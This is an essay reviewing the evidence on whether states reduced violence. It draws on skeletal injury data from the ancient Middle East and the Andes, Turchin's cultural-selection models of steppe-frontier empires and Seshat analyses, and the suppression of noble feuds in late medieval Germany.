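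People arguing over Pinker's claim often merge three questions: whether foragers were violent, whether early farmers were more violent than foragers, and whether states then reduced violence. The answers don't depend on one another, so someone can think that foragers were fairly peaceful and still accept that states later reduced violence among farmers.

### Reading an injured skull

If a bone has begun to heal, the person survived the injury for at least a while, and archaeologists call the injury antemortem. A perimortem injury happened at about the time of death, when the bone was still fresh, and shows no healing. Old bone has lost much of its collagen, the protein that makes it flexible, so it tends to break at right angles to its surface, and the broken edge often differs in color from the rest of the bone. Archaeologists use these differences to exclude most of the damage done after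 burial.

Researchers also have to distinguish injuries caused by blows from those caused by accidents. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) counted a skull injury only if it was above where a hat brim would sit, because attackers usually hit people above that line and falls usually injure them below it. They acknowledge that the rule misclassifies some injuries.

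Even an injury that was certainly caused by a blow could have happened in a battle, a brawl or an attack by a husband. The position of the wound helps a little in telling which. Among the Chinchorro, who fished on the desert coast of northern Chile, most wounds were on the front and left side of the skull, where a right-handed opponent would hit someone facing him. *Patterns of War in the Andes* (Arkush and Tung 2013) combines injuries with evidence from settlements, since fights within a village don't lead its people to build walls or move to hilltops.

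Much violence leaves no mark on the skeleton. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* reports that only 68% of the victims of modern fatal assaults have a skeletal injury, and the share is far lower for assaults that people survive. The people buried in a cemetery can also be an unrepresentative sample. A man who died in a distant battle may not have been buried there, while a society that admired warriors may have given them better graves, which archaeologists are more likely to find. Researchers usually leave out massacre pits, where nearly everyone is a victim. Some may also not publish samples without injuries, which would make the past look more violent than it was.

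The share of skeletons with injuries also depends on how long people lived, as well as on the yearly rate of injury. Suppose 0.5% of adults suffer a skull fracture each year. Someone who dies after 20 years of adult life then has about a 10% chance of having had one, and someone who dies after 30 years has about a 14% chance. A population that lives longer will therefore have more healed fractures, even if it is no more violent.

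### Foragers and the first farmers

People have killed each other for a very long time. *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis* (2026) describes Sima de los Huesos, a Spanish site about 430,000 years old, where nine skulls have unhealed injuries that look like the result of violence, including one with two wounds from the same object. Archaeology Magazine's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) reports a partly healed wound from a sharp object in a person from Qafzeh Cave in Israel. We can't tell from a few cases like these how common killing was, or whether groups fought wars.

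Pinker's critics have mostly attacked his estimates for foragers, which implied that about 15% of them died violently. The essay *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* summarizes the main objections. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson reexamined the archaeological cases Pinker cited and argued that several should not count as evidence of war, because they were single deaths, duplicates or highly unusual sites. Another of Pinker's sources counted Ache and Hiwi foragers killed by frontier ranchers as war deaths. Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reviewed the skeletons from before about 8000 BC and found "little, if any, reliable indication of war." Douglas Fry classified only 38% of nomadic forager societies in one sample as warring. In a second sample, which he studied with Patrik Söderberg, about half the societies had no killings by more than one attacker.

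However, few skeletons survive from before 8000 BC, so the absence of signs of war among them is weak evidence of peace. Foragers found dead at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan and Nataruk in Kenya may have been victims of war, though archaeologists dispute both cases. The same essay relied on both of Fry's studies, but the anthropologist Luke Glowacki criticized them in 2025, and its author is now less sure of their results. Another weakness of Fry's method is that governments had already pacified many foragers by the time anthropologists arrived, so recent peoples may look more peaceful than their ancestors were.

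Foragers probably killed each other far more often than people in most countries do today, but much less often than Pinker first estimated. In *Violence Before Agriculture*, Halstead and Thomson (2022) note that most studies of small-scale societies concern farmers, although 96% of human history came before farming. After separating foragers from farmers and making adjustments, they estimated that violence caused 3.4% of deaths before agriculture and 9.2% among early farmers. If about 3 in 100 people died each year from all causes, those shares give the table's rates of 103 and 277 per 100,000 people a year.

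Early farmers were more violent on average, so farming may have made violence more likely, but the amount of violence varied widely. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and Smith, 2023) lists skull injuries in six parts of Europe, ranging from 7.4% of people in France to 16.9% in Denmark. Unhealed injuries averaged about 3%. Some farmers lived for centuries without much violence. In the Andes, for example, war became widespread only about 1,000 years after people came to depend on irrigated crops.

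### Injuries in the Middle East, 12,000 to 400 BCE

Baten and colleagues collected records of 3,539 people aged 15 or over from Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They found skull injuries or weapon wounds on 323 people (9.1%), and nearly all of these were skull injuries. They then compared each period with the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, when the first cities grew.

In the table below, a negative number means fewer injuries than in the Chalcolithic. The scale is logarithmic, so −0.7 is roughly half the Chalcolithic level. The conversion is inexact because the researchers added a small constant to each share. The estimates adjust for region, for whether a site was a town or a village, and for battle sites and royal tombs, which sometimes hold servants killed to be buried with their rulers.

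| Period | Dates (BCE) | Skeletons | Injuries relative to the Chalcolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic, with a few earlier | 12,000–4500 | 1,186 | −1.33 |
| Chalcolithic | 4500–3300 | 581 | 0 |
| Early Bronze Age | 3300–2000 | 1,175 | −0.80 |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2000–1550 | 199 | −1.82 |
| Late Bronze Age | 1550–1200 | 65 | +0.72 (not significant) |
| Iron Age | 1200–400 | 333 | −1.11 |

The low level of injuries in the Neolithic and the peak in the Chalcolithic are the clearest results. The decline in the Bronze Age also remained when Baten and colleagues controlled for drought, iron weapons, horses and settlement size. They considered whether changes in burial could have produced the decline. Far more warriors' graves with bronze weapons date from after 3000 BCE, so if archaeologists were finding more warriors, injuries should have increased, but they fell. Inequality is also unlikely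 to explain the decline, because it rose throughout the Bronze Age.

The evidence for a decline is weaker within individual regions. Two thirds of the skeletons came from Turkey, where the difference in violence between the Chalcolithic and Early Bronze Age samples was not statistically significant. Violence clearly fell in the Levant. Iran supplied only two skeletons from the whole Bronze Age. Mesopotamia, where some of the first states arose, supplied only 12 from the Chalcolithic, so the data can't reliably show how violent it was just before those states became strong.

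The evidence for the later rise is weaker still. It depends on 65 skeletons from the Late Bronze Age and on a comparison with the Middle Bronze Age, which had unusually little violence and also has a small sample. With all the controls included, the estimates for the Iron Age and the Early Bronze Age are practically the same, at about −0.75. Violence probably increased after 1550 BCE, but it is not clear that it rose above the level of the first Bronze Age states.

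### Why the peak came with the first cities

In the Neolithic, few people lived in the Middle East, and groups that disliked each other could keep apart. From about 4400 BCE the climate became drier, and people moved from the countryside into a few large settlements, where new elites competed for land and goods. Occasional feuds grew into larger, organized fighting. Baten and colleagues think the first governments were too weak to settle all these disputes. A ruler who has not yet beaten his rivals may add to the fighting. Armed groups in Congo, for example, fought over the coltan mines before they protected anyone.

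Baten and colleagues found no separate effect of living in a town, and people in villages also had more injuries in the Chalcolithic, so crowding inside cities can't be the whole explanation. Rivalry between settlements could have increased injuries in both towns and villages, but we can't tell from skulls which groups were fighting.

Mesopotamian states became much more capable later. Centralized kingdoms appeared in about 2500 BCE, and written laws and formal courts spread most between 2400 and 1700 BCE. Long-distance trade grew, which gave merchants and their customers more to lose from disorder. Professional soldiers and mercenaries did more of the fighting, so fewer ordinary people had to fight. Most of this fits the low level of injuries in the Middle Bronze Age. It fits the earlier decline less well, because the Early Bronze Age covers 1,300 years and we can't tell from the data whether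 injuries fell before or after those kingdoms appeared. Baten and colleagues do not claim to have shown that states caused the decline.

They also suggest that Mesopotamian kings redirected violence toward their eastern neighbors. Royal inscriptions describe campaigns there, and 18.6% of people in Iran had injuries, compared with 6.3% in Mesopotamia. But only two of the Iranian skeletons date from the Bronze Age, so the comparison is weak evidence of what those kings did.

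### Hill forts in the Andes

Arkush and Tung found skull or face injuries in 20.5% of 3,448 Andean adults. They counted broken noses and other facial injuries that Baten and colleagues left out, so the higher rate does not show that the Andes were twice as violent as the Middle East. Changes over time within each region are more informative than the difference between the regions.

For thousands of years, violence in the Andes was local. At Paloma, a fishing village on the coast of Peru, none of 69 adult skulls had a fracture. Among the Chinchorro, 19% of adults had one. Their desert coast had only a few places with fresh water, so people who quarreled had nowhere to go, as in Carneiro's theory of how states began. War became widespread only after about 400 BC, some 5,000 years after coastal people had settled in permanent villages. Many people then moved to hilltops and built forts, particularly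 in northern Peru.

The states that followed had mixed effects on violence. As the Moche state took control of valleys on the north coast, people in the lower valleys gave up many of their defensive sites. But at one Moche temple, captors tortured, killed and dismembered about 107 young men over at least two centuries. After AD 600, the Wari built the first Andean empire. They collected human heads as trophies, and chemical tests on 18 of the heads showed that 14 belonged to people from outside the Wari heartland. In an elite district of the Wari capital, 42% of adults had healed skull injuries, so the empire's upper class seems to have done much of its fighting.

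A second and larger wave of war lasted from about AD 1000 to 1450. Arkush's *War, Chronology, and Causality in the Titicaca Basin* describes people leaving good farmland to live on high ridges, in forts called *pukaras*. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, a summary of recent work that draws on Arkush's 2022 book, reports that over 30% of skeletons in some highland regions have injuries. Arkush's radiocarbon dates from the forts are evidence against the view, held by many scholars, that the wars were a direct result of the collapse of the Wari and of Tiwanaku, a state near Lake Titicaca, in about AD 1000.

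After the Inca conquered the region, people moved to places that were harder to defend, and injuries became less common. Violence may have fallen by more than the skeletons show. The Inca ruled most of their empire for less than a century before the Spanish arrived in 1532, so some people in Inca cemeteries had probably been wounded in the earlier wars.

The Inca heartland does not fit this pattern. Andrushko and Torres (2011), in *Skeletal evidence for Inca warfare from the Cuzco region of Peru*, separated severe skull injuries, which they associate with war, from milder ones. Severe injuries rose from 2.5% of adults before the empire to 7.8% under it. All of these were at sites on the edge of the region. Arkush and Tung suggest that some subjects of the Wari and the Inca were injured while serving in imperial armies. If so, many subjects could be injured even when an empire had stopped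 them from raiding each other.

### States against climate and crowding

The largest study of the Andes found almost no effect of states on violence. In *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025), McCool, Wilson and colleagues, including Arkush, used Arkush's database, which had grown to 7,983 adults. They trained a statistical model to use the climate, population density and type of government (no state, a state, or the Inca empire) that a person had lived under to predict whether that person had a violent injury.

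On the coast, the predicted chance of having no injury was 82% at every level of government. Inland it was 71% to 72%, and slightly lower under states. Population density mattered much more. Inland, the chance was 67% where people were most crowded and as high as 80% elsewhere. Unstable climates were also associated with more violence, although the researchers inferred much of the instability from average rainfall and temperature. On this evidence, the calm under the Inca could have come partly from a more stable climate, whether or not average conditions were good for farming.

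McCool and colleagues rightly call their result on states tentative. A three-level scale puts a state with working courts in the same category as one that lived by raiding. If some states reduced violence while others increased it, the average effect could be close to zero. The model was also only moderately accurate. Given one injured person and one uninjured person, it would pick the injured one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The finding of no average effect is still a serious problem for Pinker's claim, which was about states in general.

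### Whether states reduced violence

Manuel Eisner and Peng reviewed skeletal evidence from several continents in 2026. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, a summary of their review, reports that roughly 10 to 25% of adults in Europe, the Andes, the Levant, northern China and Mesoamerica had skull injuries. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, another summary, reports that only 1 to 3% of people in ordinary cemeteries had unhealed skull injuries. If a third of killings leave no mark on the bones, the 3% figure rises to about 4.5%. To reach the 15% that Pinker once cited, four in five killings would have to leave no mark on the skull.

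Eisner and Peng found no steady decline in violence from prehistory to the present. In a few regions, including the southern Andes, the people with the fewest injuries lived in settled communities without a state. Some of the highest levels of violence came during civil wars and the collapse of empires. They conclude that states can reduce violence under certain conditions, but "their mere presence does not guarantee pacification."

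Stateless villagers were safer than people whose state had just collapsed, although neither had a Leviathan. In Frank's model of policing, a group that loses its police is more competitive than one that never had any, but there are simpler explanations. States tend to collapse during droughts and invasions, and they leave behind larger populations, trained soldiers and rivals who each hope to take over. Pinker could cite such periods as support for his view, since they suggest that the state had been suppressing violence. But they also mean that a state that makes its people dependent on its protection and then fails can leave them in more danger than if they had never had one.

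Pinker accepts that states kill too. He calls the early large states slaveholding theocracies that practiced human sacrifice, but quotes Matthew White's view that "Chaos is deadlier than tyranny." In the Iron Age, Assyrian kings expanded their territory through military campaigns and deported whole populations. Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2025) describes research on Pueblo Bonito, a settlement in New Mexico, where elites seem to have used extreme violence to keep order when food was short. It could be hard to tell this kind of peace from good government by examining skeletons, because people who are too frightened to fight also have few fractures.

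The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pinker's. Some established states, such as those of Middle Bronze Age Mesopotamia and the Inca, probably reduced violence among their own subjects. The first states did not do so reliably, and nobody has shown that they cut violent death fivefold. Even where injuries fell, cemeteries give an incomplete count of violent deaths. Arkush and Tung describe Andean states as protecting their interiors while pushing war out to their frontiers, and a cemetery in the interior does not contain the soldiers who died on the frontier or the people they killed.

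## War on the steppe frontier and the growth of empires

Richard Alexander's claim that war between groups helps produce peace within them may also apply to ancient empires. If so, the institutions that kept the peace at home spread because the societies that had them won wars. This would be a case of cultural multilevel selection, the spread of institutions through competition between societies as well as between people within them. Its proponents have mostly tested it on the border between the farmers of Europe, Asia and North Africa and the mounted nomads of the Eurasian steppe, a long belt of grassland.

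### How a costly institution can spread

A duke who secedes from a kingdom keeps his province's taxes and no longer takes orders. If most dukes secede, the king can't coerce them all. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Peter Turchin, an evolutionary biologist who turned to history, describes how France broke into duchies after the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, then into counties and in places into even smaller units. Yet over the past 10,000 years large states have mostly replaced small ones. Turchin argues that this happened because large kingdoms tend to win wars against small ones, even though dukes gain by leaving.

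Turchin (2010), in *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity*, used the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, to work out which pressure wins. An institution that costs its bearers spreads if its advantage to whole societies, multiplied by how much societies differ in it, exceeds its disadvantage to individuals, multiplied by how much they differ within a society. Suppose the institution is a rule that people must serve in a common army. Each person who follows it loses c, and everyone in a society gains b times the share of members who follow it. Then

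w̄Δp = (b − c)B − cW

Here p is the share of all people who follow the rule, Δp is its change over a generation, and w̄ is people's average success. B is the variance between societies, and W is the average variance within them. The rule spreads if bF > c, where F = B/(B + W) is the fraction of the total variation that lies between societies. F plays much the same role as relatedness does in Frank's model of policing.

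The table shows two societies of 100 people each, with c = 0.1, b = 0.5 and a basic success of 1.

| | Society A | Society B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share following the rule at first | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| People a generation later | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| Share following the rule a generation later | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The rule becomes rarer within each society because people who ignore it do better than their neighbors, but it becomes more common overall because society A grows faster. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, quote two biologists' summary of the idea: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

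In the equation, a society can have offspring through conquest or imitation. If society A conquers a village and replaces its laws, the village counts as A's offspring. It also counts if it copies A's laws without a war because they seem to work. When conquered people take up their rulers' customs, those customs gain followers. Assimilation also preserves the differences that selection needs, because migrants who adopt local customs make two societies more alike in their genes but not in their customs. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, found that F was up to about 0.2 for customs in different East African ethnic groups. For genes, they cite a maximum of 0.002 among 27 neighboring groups in Congo. By the formula, at these values a custom could spread if b were more than five times c, while a gene could spread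 only if b were more than 500 times c.

The equation only accounts for the results of competition, so it holds regardless of why some societies win. Predicting where large states will arise also requires a theory of where societies differ most and where losing a war is most likely to destroy them.

### Farmers and horsemen

Turchin thought both conditions held on the steppe frontier, where farmers faced nomads with a different way of life. He looked at what happened to the people of conquered cities and found that genocide was about ten times as common in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups. Over 90% of the largest historical empires arose in regions he classified as steppe frontiers.

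Nomads north of the Black and Caspian seas developed effective cavalry, with saddles and powerful bows, in about 1000 BCE. They could raid a farming state and then retreat into grassland where its army found no towns to capture and little to eat. Many rulers eventually paid them in luxury goods and trading rights. A larger state could support a larger army but also had more to extort, so the nomads formed confederations. Turchin suggested that each side's growth drove the other's, as with the Han empire in China and the Xiongnu nomads to its north.

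A large state also has to stop its provinces from fighting each other or leaving. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, use the term "ultrasocial" for the institutions that hold such a state together. These institutions include professional officials, schools that train an elite for the whole empire, religions open to every people, and trust between ethnic groups. They are a burden to maintain and are easily lost. An ethnic group that helps only its own members can exploit one that trusts outsiders, and parts of western Europe lost their professional officials after Rome fell. But states threatened by nomads were less likely to survive without ultrasocial institutions.

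### A simulated Old World

The 2013 study turned this theory into a simulation covering 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. It divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometers wide and recorded each square's elevation and whether people farmed there. Every farming square began as an independent state. Squares next to the steppe began with advanced military technology, which then spread from neighbor to neighbor. Communities rarely gained ultrasocial institutions and lost them much more often.

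States in the simulation attack their neighbors, and mountains help the defender. A state's power is 1 + βUS, where S is its number of squares, U is the average number of ultrasocial institutions per square, and β is how much those institutions matter in war. An attack succeeds with a probability equal to the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by their sum. If β is 1, a state of ten squares with two institutions each has a power of 21, and a state of ten squares with one each has a power of 11. The stronger state wins about 31% of its attacks on the weaker one, and the weaker one wins none.

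A conquered square may take on the winner's institutions through conversion, the replacement of its elite, expulsion or killing. This is more likely when the winner has better military technology. The risk that a state breaks up rises with its size and falls with the number of its ultrasocial institutions.

Turchin and colleagues compared the results with maps of all states larger than about 100,000 square kilometers. The table gives the share of the variation in these states' locations that each version of the simulation explained.

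| Version of the simulation | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology doesn't affect cultural replacement | 16% |

This is a good fit for such a simple model, and it stayed at about 50% or better over a broad range of settings. The drop to 17% is the most informative result because it shows that the fit depends on starting at the steppe. A later statistical study, *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), likewise found more large states near the steppe and where people had farmed for longest. It did not find more of them on land with more natural potential for farming.

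The simulation can't test whether internal cooperation won the wars, because the formula for power assumes that it did. A state of a thousand squares with no ultrasocial institutions has a power of 1, no more than a single village. No one measured the institutions historically, either. The maps show only where large states were, so another theory in which the steppe matters could fit them equally well.

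### Empires without cultural selection

Bennett (2022) built such a theory in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. Bennett objected that the 2013 simulation had nomads threatening farmers along the whole steppe from 1500 BCE, centuries too early, and that it produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed. The simulation also failed to reproduce the sharp growth of the largest states after 600 BCE.

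In Bennett's model, every state has equally good institutions. Warriors live off the farmers and conquer land as far as they can carry supplies. Cavalry appears in 1000 BCE and spreads across the steppe over about 500 years. States threatened by nomads learn to supply armies over longer distances. Once a state can no longer expand, its warrior class keeps growing but its land does not. When the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number it can support, the state splits in a civil war. All of the largest simulated empires ended this way.

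The model explained 73% of the variation. This figure is not quite comparable with the 65%, because Bennett counted only states above 200,000 square kilometers, included nomadic confederations, and chose some settings to match the historical timing. The model also filled Europe after 500 CE with a few large empires instead of the many small states that existed. Still, the result shows that the general pattern of empires can arise from conquest and population growth, without better-behaved societies replacing worse ones.

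A supporter of cultural selection could reply that some selection remains in Bennett's model, since states facing a more efficient army improve their own, and new states that emerge from a civil war inherit the improvement. But this selection spreads skill at supplying an army, and peace among the warriors lasts only while there is land left to take. This account of internal peace is less flattering than Turchin's, and we can't tell from the maps which is right.

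### Seventeen explanations

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested the theory against its rivals with Seshat, a databank in which researchers code facts about past societies. They used 373 societies from 35 regions, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE, and measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy, and how specialized its government was, for example whether it had full-time judges.

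They then tried to predict these measures from 17 variables a century earlier, covering farming, public works, trade, population, class divisions, religion and war. Including or leaving out each variable gave more than 100,000 possible models, and they chose the best using a score that penalizes extra variables.

The arrival of iron weapons and cavalry, which the study combined into one variable, was by far the strongest predictor. The variety of a society's weapons and defenses, the productivity of its farming, and how long people had farmed in the region also improved the predictions. Models based on farming and public services scored 23 to 63 points worse, and a gap of 10 points leaves the weaker model with essentially no support.

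In the fitted equation, gaining both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to a society's size score a century later. Each point represents a tenfold difference in size, so the society is about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The effect accumulates over later centuries. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of more than a million square kilometers appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

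Irrigation was one of the variables that failed. This doesn't refute the evidence that the first states in southern Iraq formed where people needed canals, because the Seshat study averages over 35 regions and mostly concerns how existing states grew. Turchin and colleagues chose not to define states by Weber's monopoly of force, partly because premodern states often did not try to establish one. The study also doesn't measure killings or civil wars, so we can't infer from it that people inside these states were safer.

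### What the regression can say about cause

A regression of this kind tests whether one variable helps predict another a century later, controlling for the second variable's earlier value. This is better than a simple correlation because a cause should come before its effect. The case is strongest for cavalry. People without a state invented it once, and it reached different regions at very different times, so large states can't have first produced it. Horses reached the Americas only with the Spanish, and by the 18th century the Comanche had used them to dominate the southern Great Plains.

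The method can't rule out a hidden cause that spread along the same routes at the same time. It also can't separate the effects of cavalry and iron, because the two spread together. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier Seshat study, also found this. Iron makes better plows as well as better swords, so some of the apparent effect of war could be an effect of farming. The timing suggests cavalry mattered more, since the first very large empires followed it after a much more consistent delay than they followed iron. Turchin and colleagues call their causal conclusions provisional.

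Historians often don't know whether an ancient society had a given institution, so studies must decide how to treat missing data. In 2019 several of Seshat's founders reported in *Nature* that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reports that most of the relevant data were missing and that the study had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that there were none. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the paper was retracted in 2021. The Seshat team's new analysis, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), concluded that complexity and moralizing religion have common causes and that neither directly produces the other.

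The 2022 study of states fills most gaps in its data by imputation, using a range of plausible values and checking how much the results vary. But it counts a weapon as absent unless there is evidence that people used it. Large societies with writing leave more evidence, so this rule could make them look better armed, relative to small societies, than they were. The result for iron and cavalry is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on separate data about when each technology reached a region.

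Few of the tests are fully independent. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed 127 works in this field and found that Turchin wrote or co-wrote more than a third. Other scholars object that patterns across many societies don't demonstrate a mechanism, or that the method ignores chance and local context. Turchin replies that large populations can behave regularly even when individuals are unpredictable, as a gas does although its molecules move chaotically. This is reasonable for averages over 35 regions, but it doesn't help with gaps in the data. Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution* reports that Turchin wants to put failed theories "to bed, once and for all," but the retraction is a good reason to be slower to rule theories out.

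### Herders in northern Kenya

Handley and Mathew tested the theory among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, compete for pasture and water, and raid each other. These groups have no central authority of their own. Turkana men beat and fine warriors in their own age group who show cowardice in a raid. If competition between cultural groups shaped whom people feel they should help, people should be most willing to help those who share their customs.

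The researchers asked 759 people about 49 customs and used the answers to calculate F for each pair of groups. F was at most 0.058 between clans of the same people, and between 0.087 and 0.215 between ethnic groups. The researchers also described 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing relief food with a hungry woman, and asked what the person should do. When F rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the chance that someone endorsed cooperating with the stranger fell by nearly half. Differences in the rules about raiding mattered most.

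Distance could also explain the result, because groups that live farther apart have more different customs (the correlation is 0.93). Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance after controlling for customs, but a regression can't cleanly separate two variables that are so closely correlated. Their stronger evidence is that raiding rules were the customs least related to distance and the best predictor of cooperation.

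The Rendille were an exception: they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan. They are few and militarily weak, and depend on the Samburu's friendship, so their elders may have chosen this policy deliberately. Elsewhere, causation could also run the other way, with groups coming to share customs after they stop raiding each other. The survey recorded what people approved of at one time and did not observe one group's rules replacing another's, so it supports the claim that cooperation tends to stop at cultural borders more directly than the claim that war produced this pattern.

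### Whom the institutions served

Another objection is that a theory of selection seems unnecessary if rulers designed institutions for their own benefit. A king who bans fighting between villages may simply want to tax both, and Tilly's European rulers built tax offices to pay for their wars. A ruler's motive can explain why he tried an institution, but such plans often fail, and competition explains why some lasted and spread. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points to many societies that shrank because they did not develop institutions able to control a larger area.

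This reply implies that competition between states favors whatever wins wars, which may or may not benefit their subjects. A state that stops village feuds so that it can conscript the villagers may defeat one whose people live better. In the Price equation, the winner's institution spreads whether or not it improves people's lives.

In *Is War Creative*, Turchin describes a public debate about whether war led to internal peace. One side argued that war moved people from villages into huge states and ultimately made their lives more peaceful. The other side thought war was an unfortunate side effect of growing complexity, which had other causes. The simulations and the Seshat study support the first side's claim that war helped to build large states. They provide much less support for its claim that war made people's lives more peaceful, and the Andean skeletons showed almost no average effect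 of states on injuries.

If internal peace spread partly because it helped groups win external wars, we should not expect it to extend to enemies. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that larger or more centralized ones killed enemies more or less indiscriminately. Where states push war out to their frontiers, as some Andean ones did, killings at home may fall while total killings rise.

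The theory also implies that internal peace is less secure without rivals. In the 2013 simulation, if war stopped, the share of communities with an ultrasocial institution would depend only on how often communities happened to gain or lose one. If a community were 20 times as likely to lose an institution as to gain it, only one community in 21 would have it in the long run. In Bennett's model, empires break up when their warriors have no more land to conquer and turn on each other. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, and neither model includes farmers or merchants who might defend the peace because they profit from it.

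## Disarming nobles in England, France, Germany and Japan

A ruler who wants peace at home has to restrain his own warriors, especially once they have no more land to conquer. In late medieval Europe and Japan, these warriors were nobles with castles and armed followers. Many of them waged private war, meaning armed conflict by lords or cities acting on their own authority inside a larger realm. Between about 1450 and 1700, rulers in Germany, England, France and Japan largely ended private war.

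### Castles, followers and the right to fight

The diplomat Philippe de Commynes wrote that in Germany a man with one servant would defy a city or even a duke if he had a small castle on a rock and 20 or 30 horsemen. Zmora, in *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, quotes this as typical of foreigners, who took German feuds for robbery. The Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued in 1939 that feuds were a lawful way to settle disputes if the nobles followed the rules. A noble first had to seek a peaceful settlement, then send his opponent a letter declaring enmity. After that he could burn and plunder until the other side negotiated.

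The rules of feuding mostly protected other nobles. Fighters attacked their opponent's peasants, and in some feuds they also raped women. The historian Gadi Algazi compared the protection that lords offered peasants to the Mafia's, because the lords were the danger they offered protection from. Tilly made much the same charge against states.

A feud could start over very little. *State, nobility, and lordship* (Zmora, 1998) describes how the bishop of Bamberg forbade the nobleman Christoph Fuchs to graze sheep on a pasture in 1462. Fuchs said he held the grazing rights, worth about three gulden a year, from the bishop of Würzburg. The quarrel grew into a war between the two bishops, who presumably cared less about the money than about which of them had authority over the land.

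Nobles elsewhere had a weaker right to fight, or none. French kings had repeatedly banned private war since the 1250s, but in the 1460s a French duke could still defeat the king in battle. English lords had no right to fight private wars, and Watts, in *Lordship and the State*, quotes an Italian visitor who called them "nothing more than rich gentlemen." But their bands of followers fought in the Wars of the Roses (1455–87), a series of civil wars. In Japan, regional lords called daimyo fought each other for more than a century after 1467. Neither the emperor nor the shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name, could stop them.

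### Germany: a ban without an army

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and some of its neighbors, consisted of hundreds of principalities, cities and small lordships under an elected monarch. In August 1495, King Maximilian I and an assembly at Worms issued the Perpetual Peace, which banned feuds. Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* notes that similar bans had been issued since 1467, but this was the first permanent one.

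The law reproduced in *Imperial Reform (1495)*, from German History in Documents and Images, forbade everyone to wage war, declare a feud, besiege a place, or feed and shelter anyone who did. An offender fell under the imperial ban, so anyone could seize him and his property. His fiefs, the lands he held from a lord, went back to that lord, who therefore gained by enforcing the law. A suspect had to swear his innocence at a hearing and counted as guilty if he stayed away. Neighbors had to chase an attacker as if he had injured them.

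These methods were of little use against a man with a fortress. Maximilian had no imperial army to send, so such cases went to an annual assembly of princes and other members of the Empire, who were supposed to help. A new tax, the Common Penny, was meant to pay for keeping order and fighting the Turks, but it failed. Nobles from Franconia, where feuds were common, resisted both the tax and the ban. According to Watts, they vowed not to sink to the level of the French nobility, "who once were also free."

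According to Ranieri (2012), in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, the court served mainly to compensate nobles for losing the right to feud. Either the victim or an imperial prosecutor could bring a case against someone who broke the peace. Half of the judges were supposed to be nobles, but those without legal training could not do the work. The court moved and suspended its work several times before settling in Speyer in 1527.

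The case of the knight Götz von Berlichingen shows how little the ban could achieve. He robbed a group of merchants in 1512 during a feud with the city of Nuremberg, and Maximilian put him under the imperial ban. Two years later Götz paid 14,000 gulden to have the ban lifted, and he was soon feuding with the archbishop of Mainz. In terms of the game of attack, the Perpetual Peace set a very high fine, but a man with a castle and allies was unlikely to be punished.

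### Princes who profited from feuds

Carroll (2012), in *Review of Hillay Zmora, 'The Feud in Early Modern Germany'*, reports that Zmora's study draws on 278 Franconian feuds, most of them between 1460 and 1520. Feuds against princes peaked in the early sixteenth century, after the ban. Zmora attributes this to princes expanding their rule at the time, which feuds helped them do. In his account, a noble family's fortunes depended most on its closeness to a prince, so nobles fought over resources that the princes needed. The feuds eventually produced an elite of noble families whose wealth and power supported the princes' governments.

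A prince could gain authority by settling a feud and territory by joining one. *The politics of violence* (Zmora, 1998) describes how, in 1466, Margrave Albrecht of Brandenburg settled a feud within the Vestenberg family over a castle. When the family began fighting again in 1471, the margrave sided against Veit von Vestenberg. Veit stormed the castle of one of the margrave's men and burned the property of others, and the margrave seized Veit's property.

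Princes also borrowed from nobles and gave them offices as security for the loans. Zmora (2006) describes how a small group of nobles in the Brandenburg family's Franconian lands came to control so many of the offices and so much of the debt that they had great power over the princes. Nobles who had lent money to a government had a good reason to want it to survive, and this incentive may have done as much for peace as any penalty.

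Noble feuds declined steeply after 1520. In 1523 the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, cities and nobles in southern Germany, destroyed 23 castles belonging to Franconian knights and their allies. The League kept the peace among its members while waging feuds against outsiders. It collapsed in the 1530s, and in 1555 a new ordinance made regional groups of princes and cities responsible for enforcing the peace. *Landfrieden* (Baumbach and Carl 2018) emphasizes that these members of the Empire, rather than the emperor alone, enforced it.

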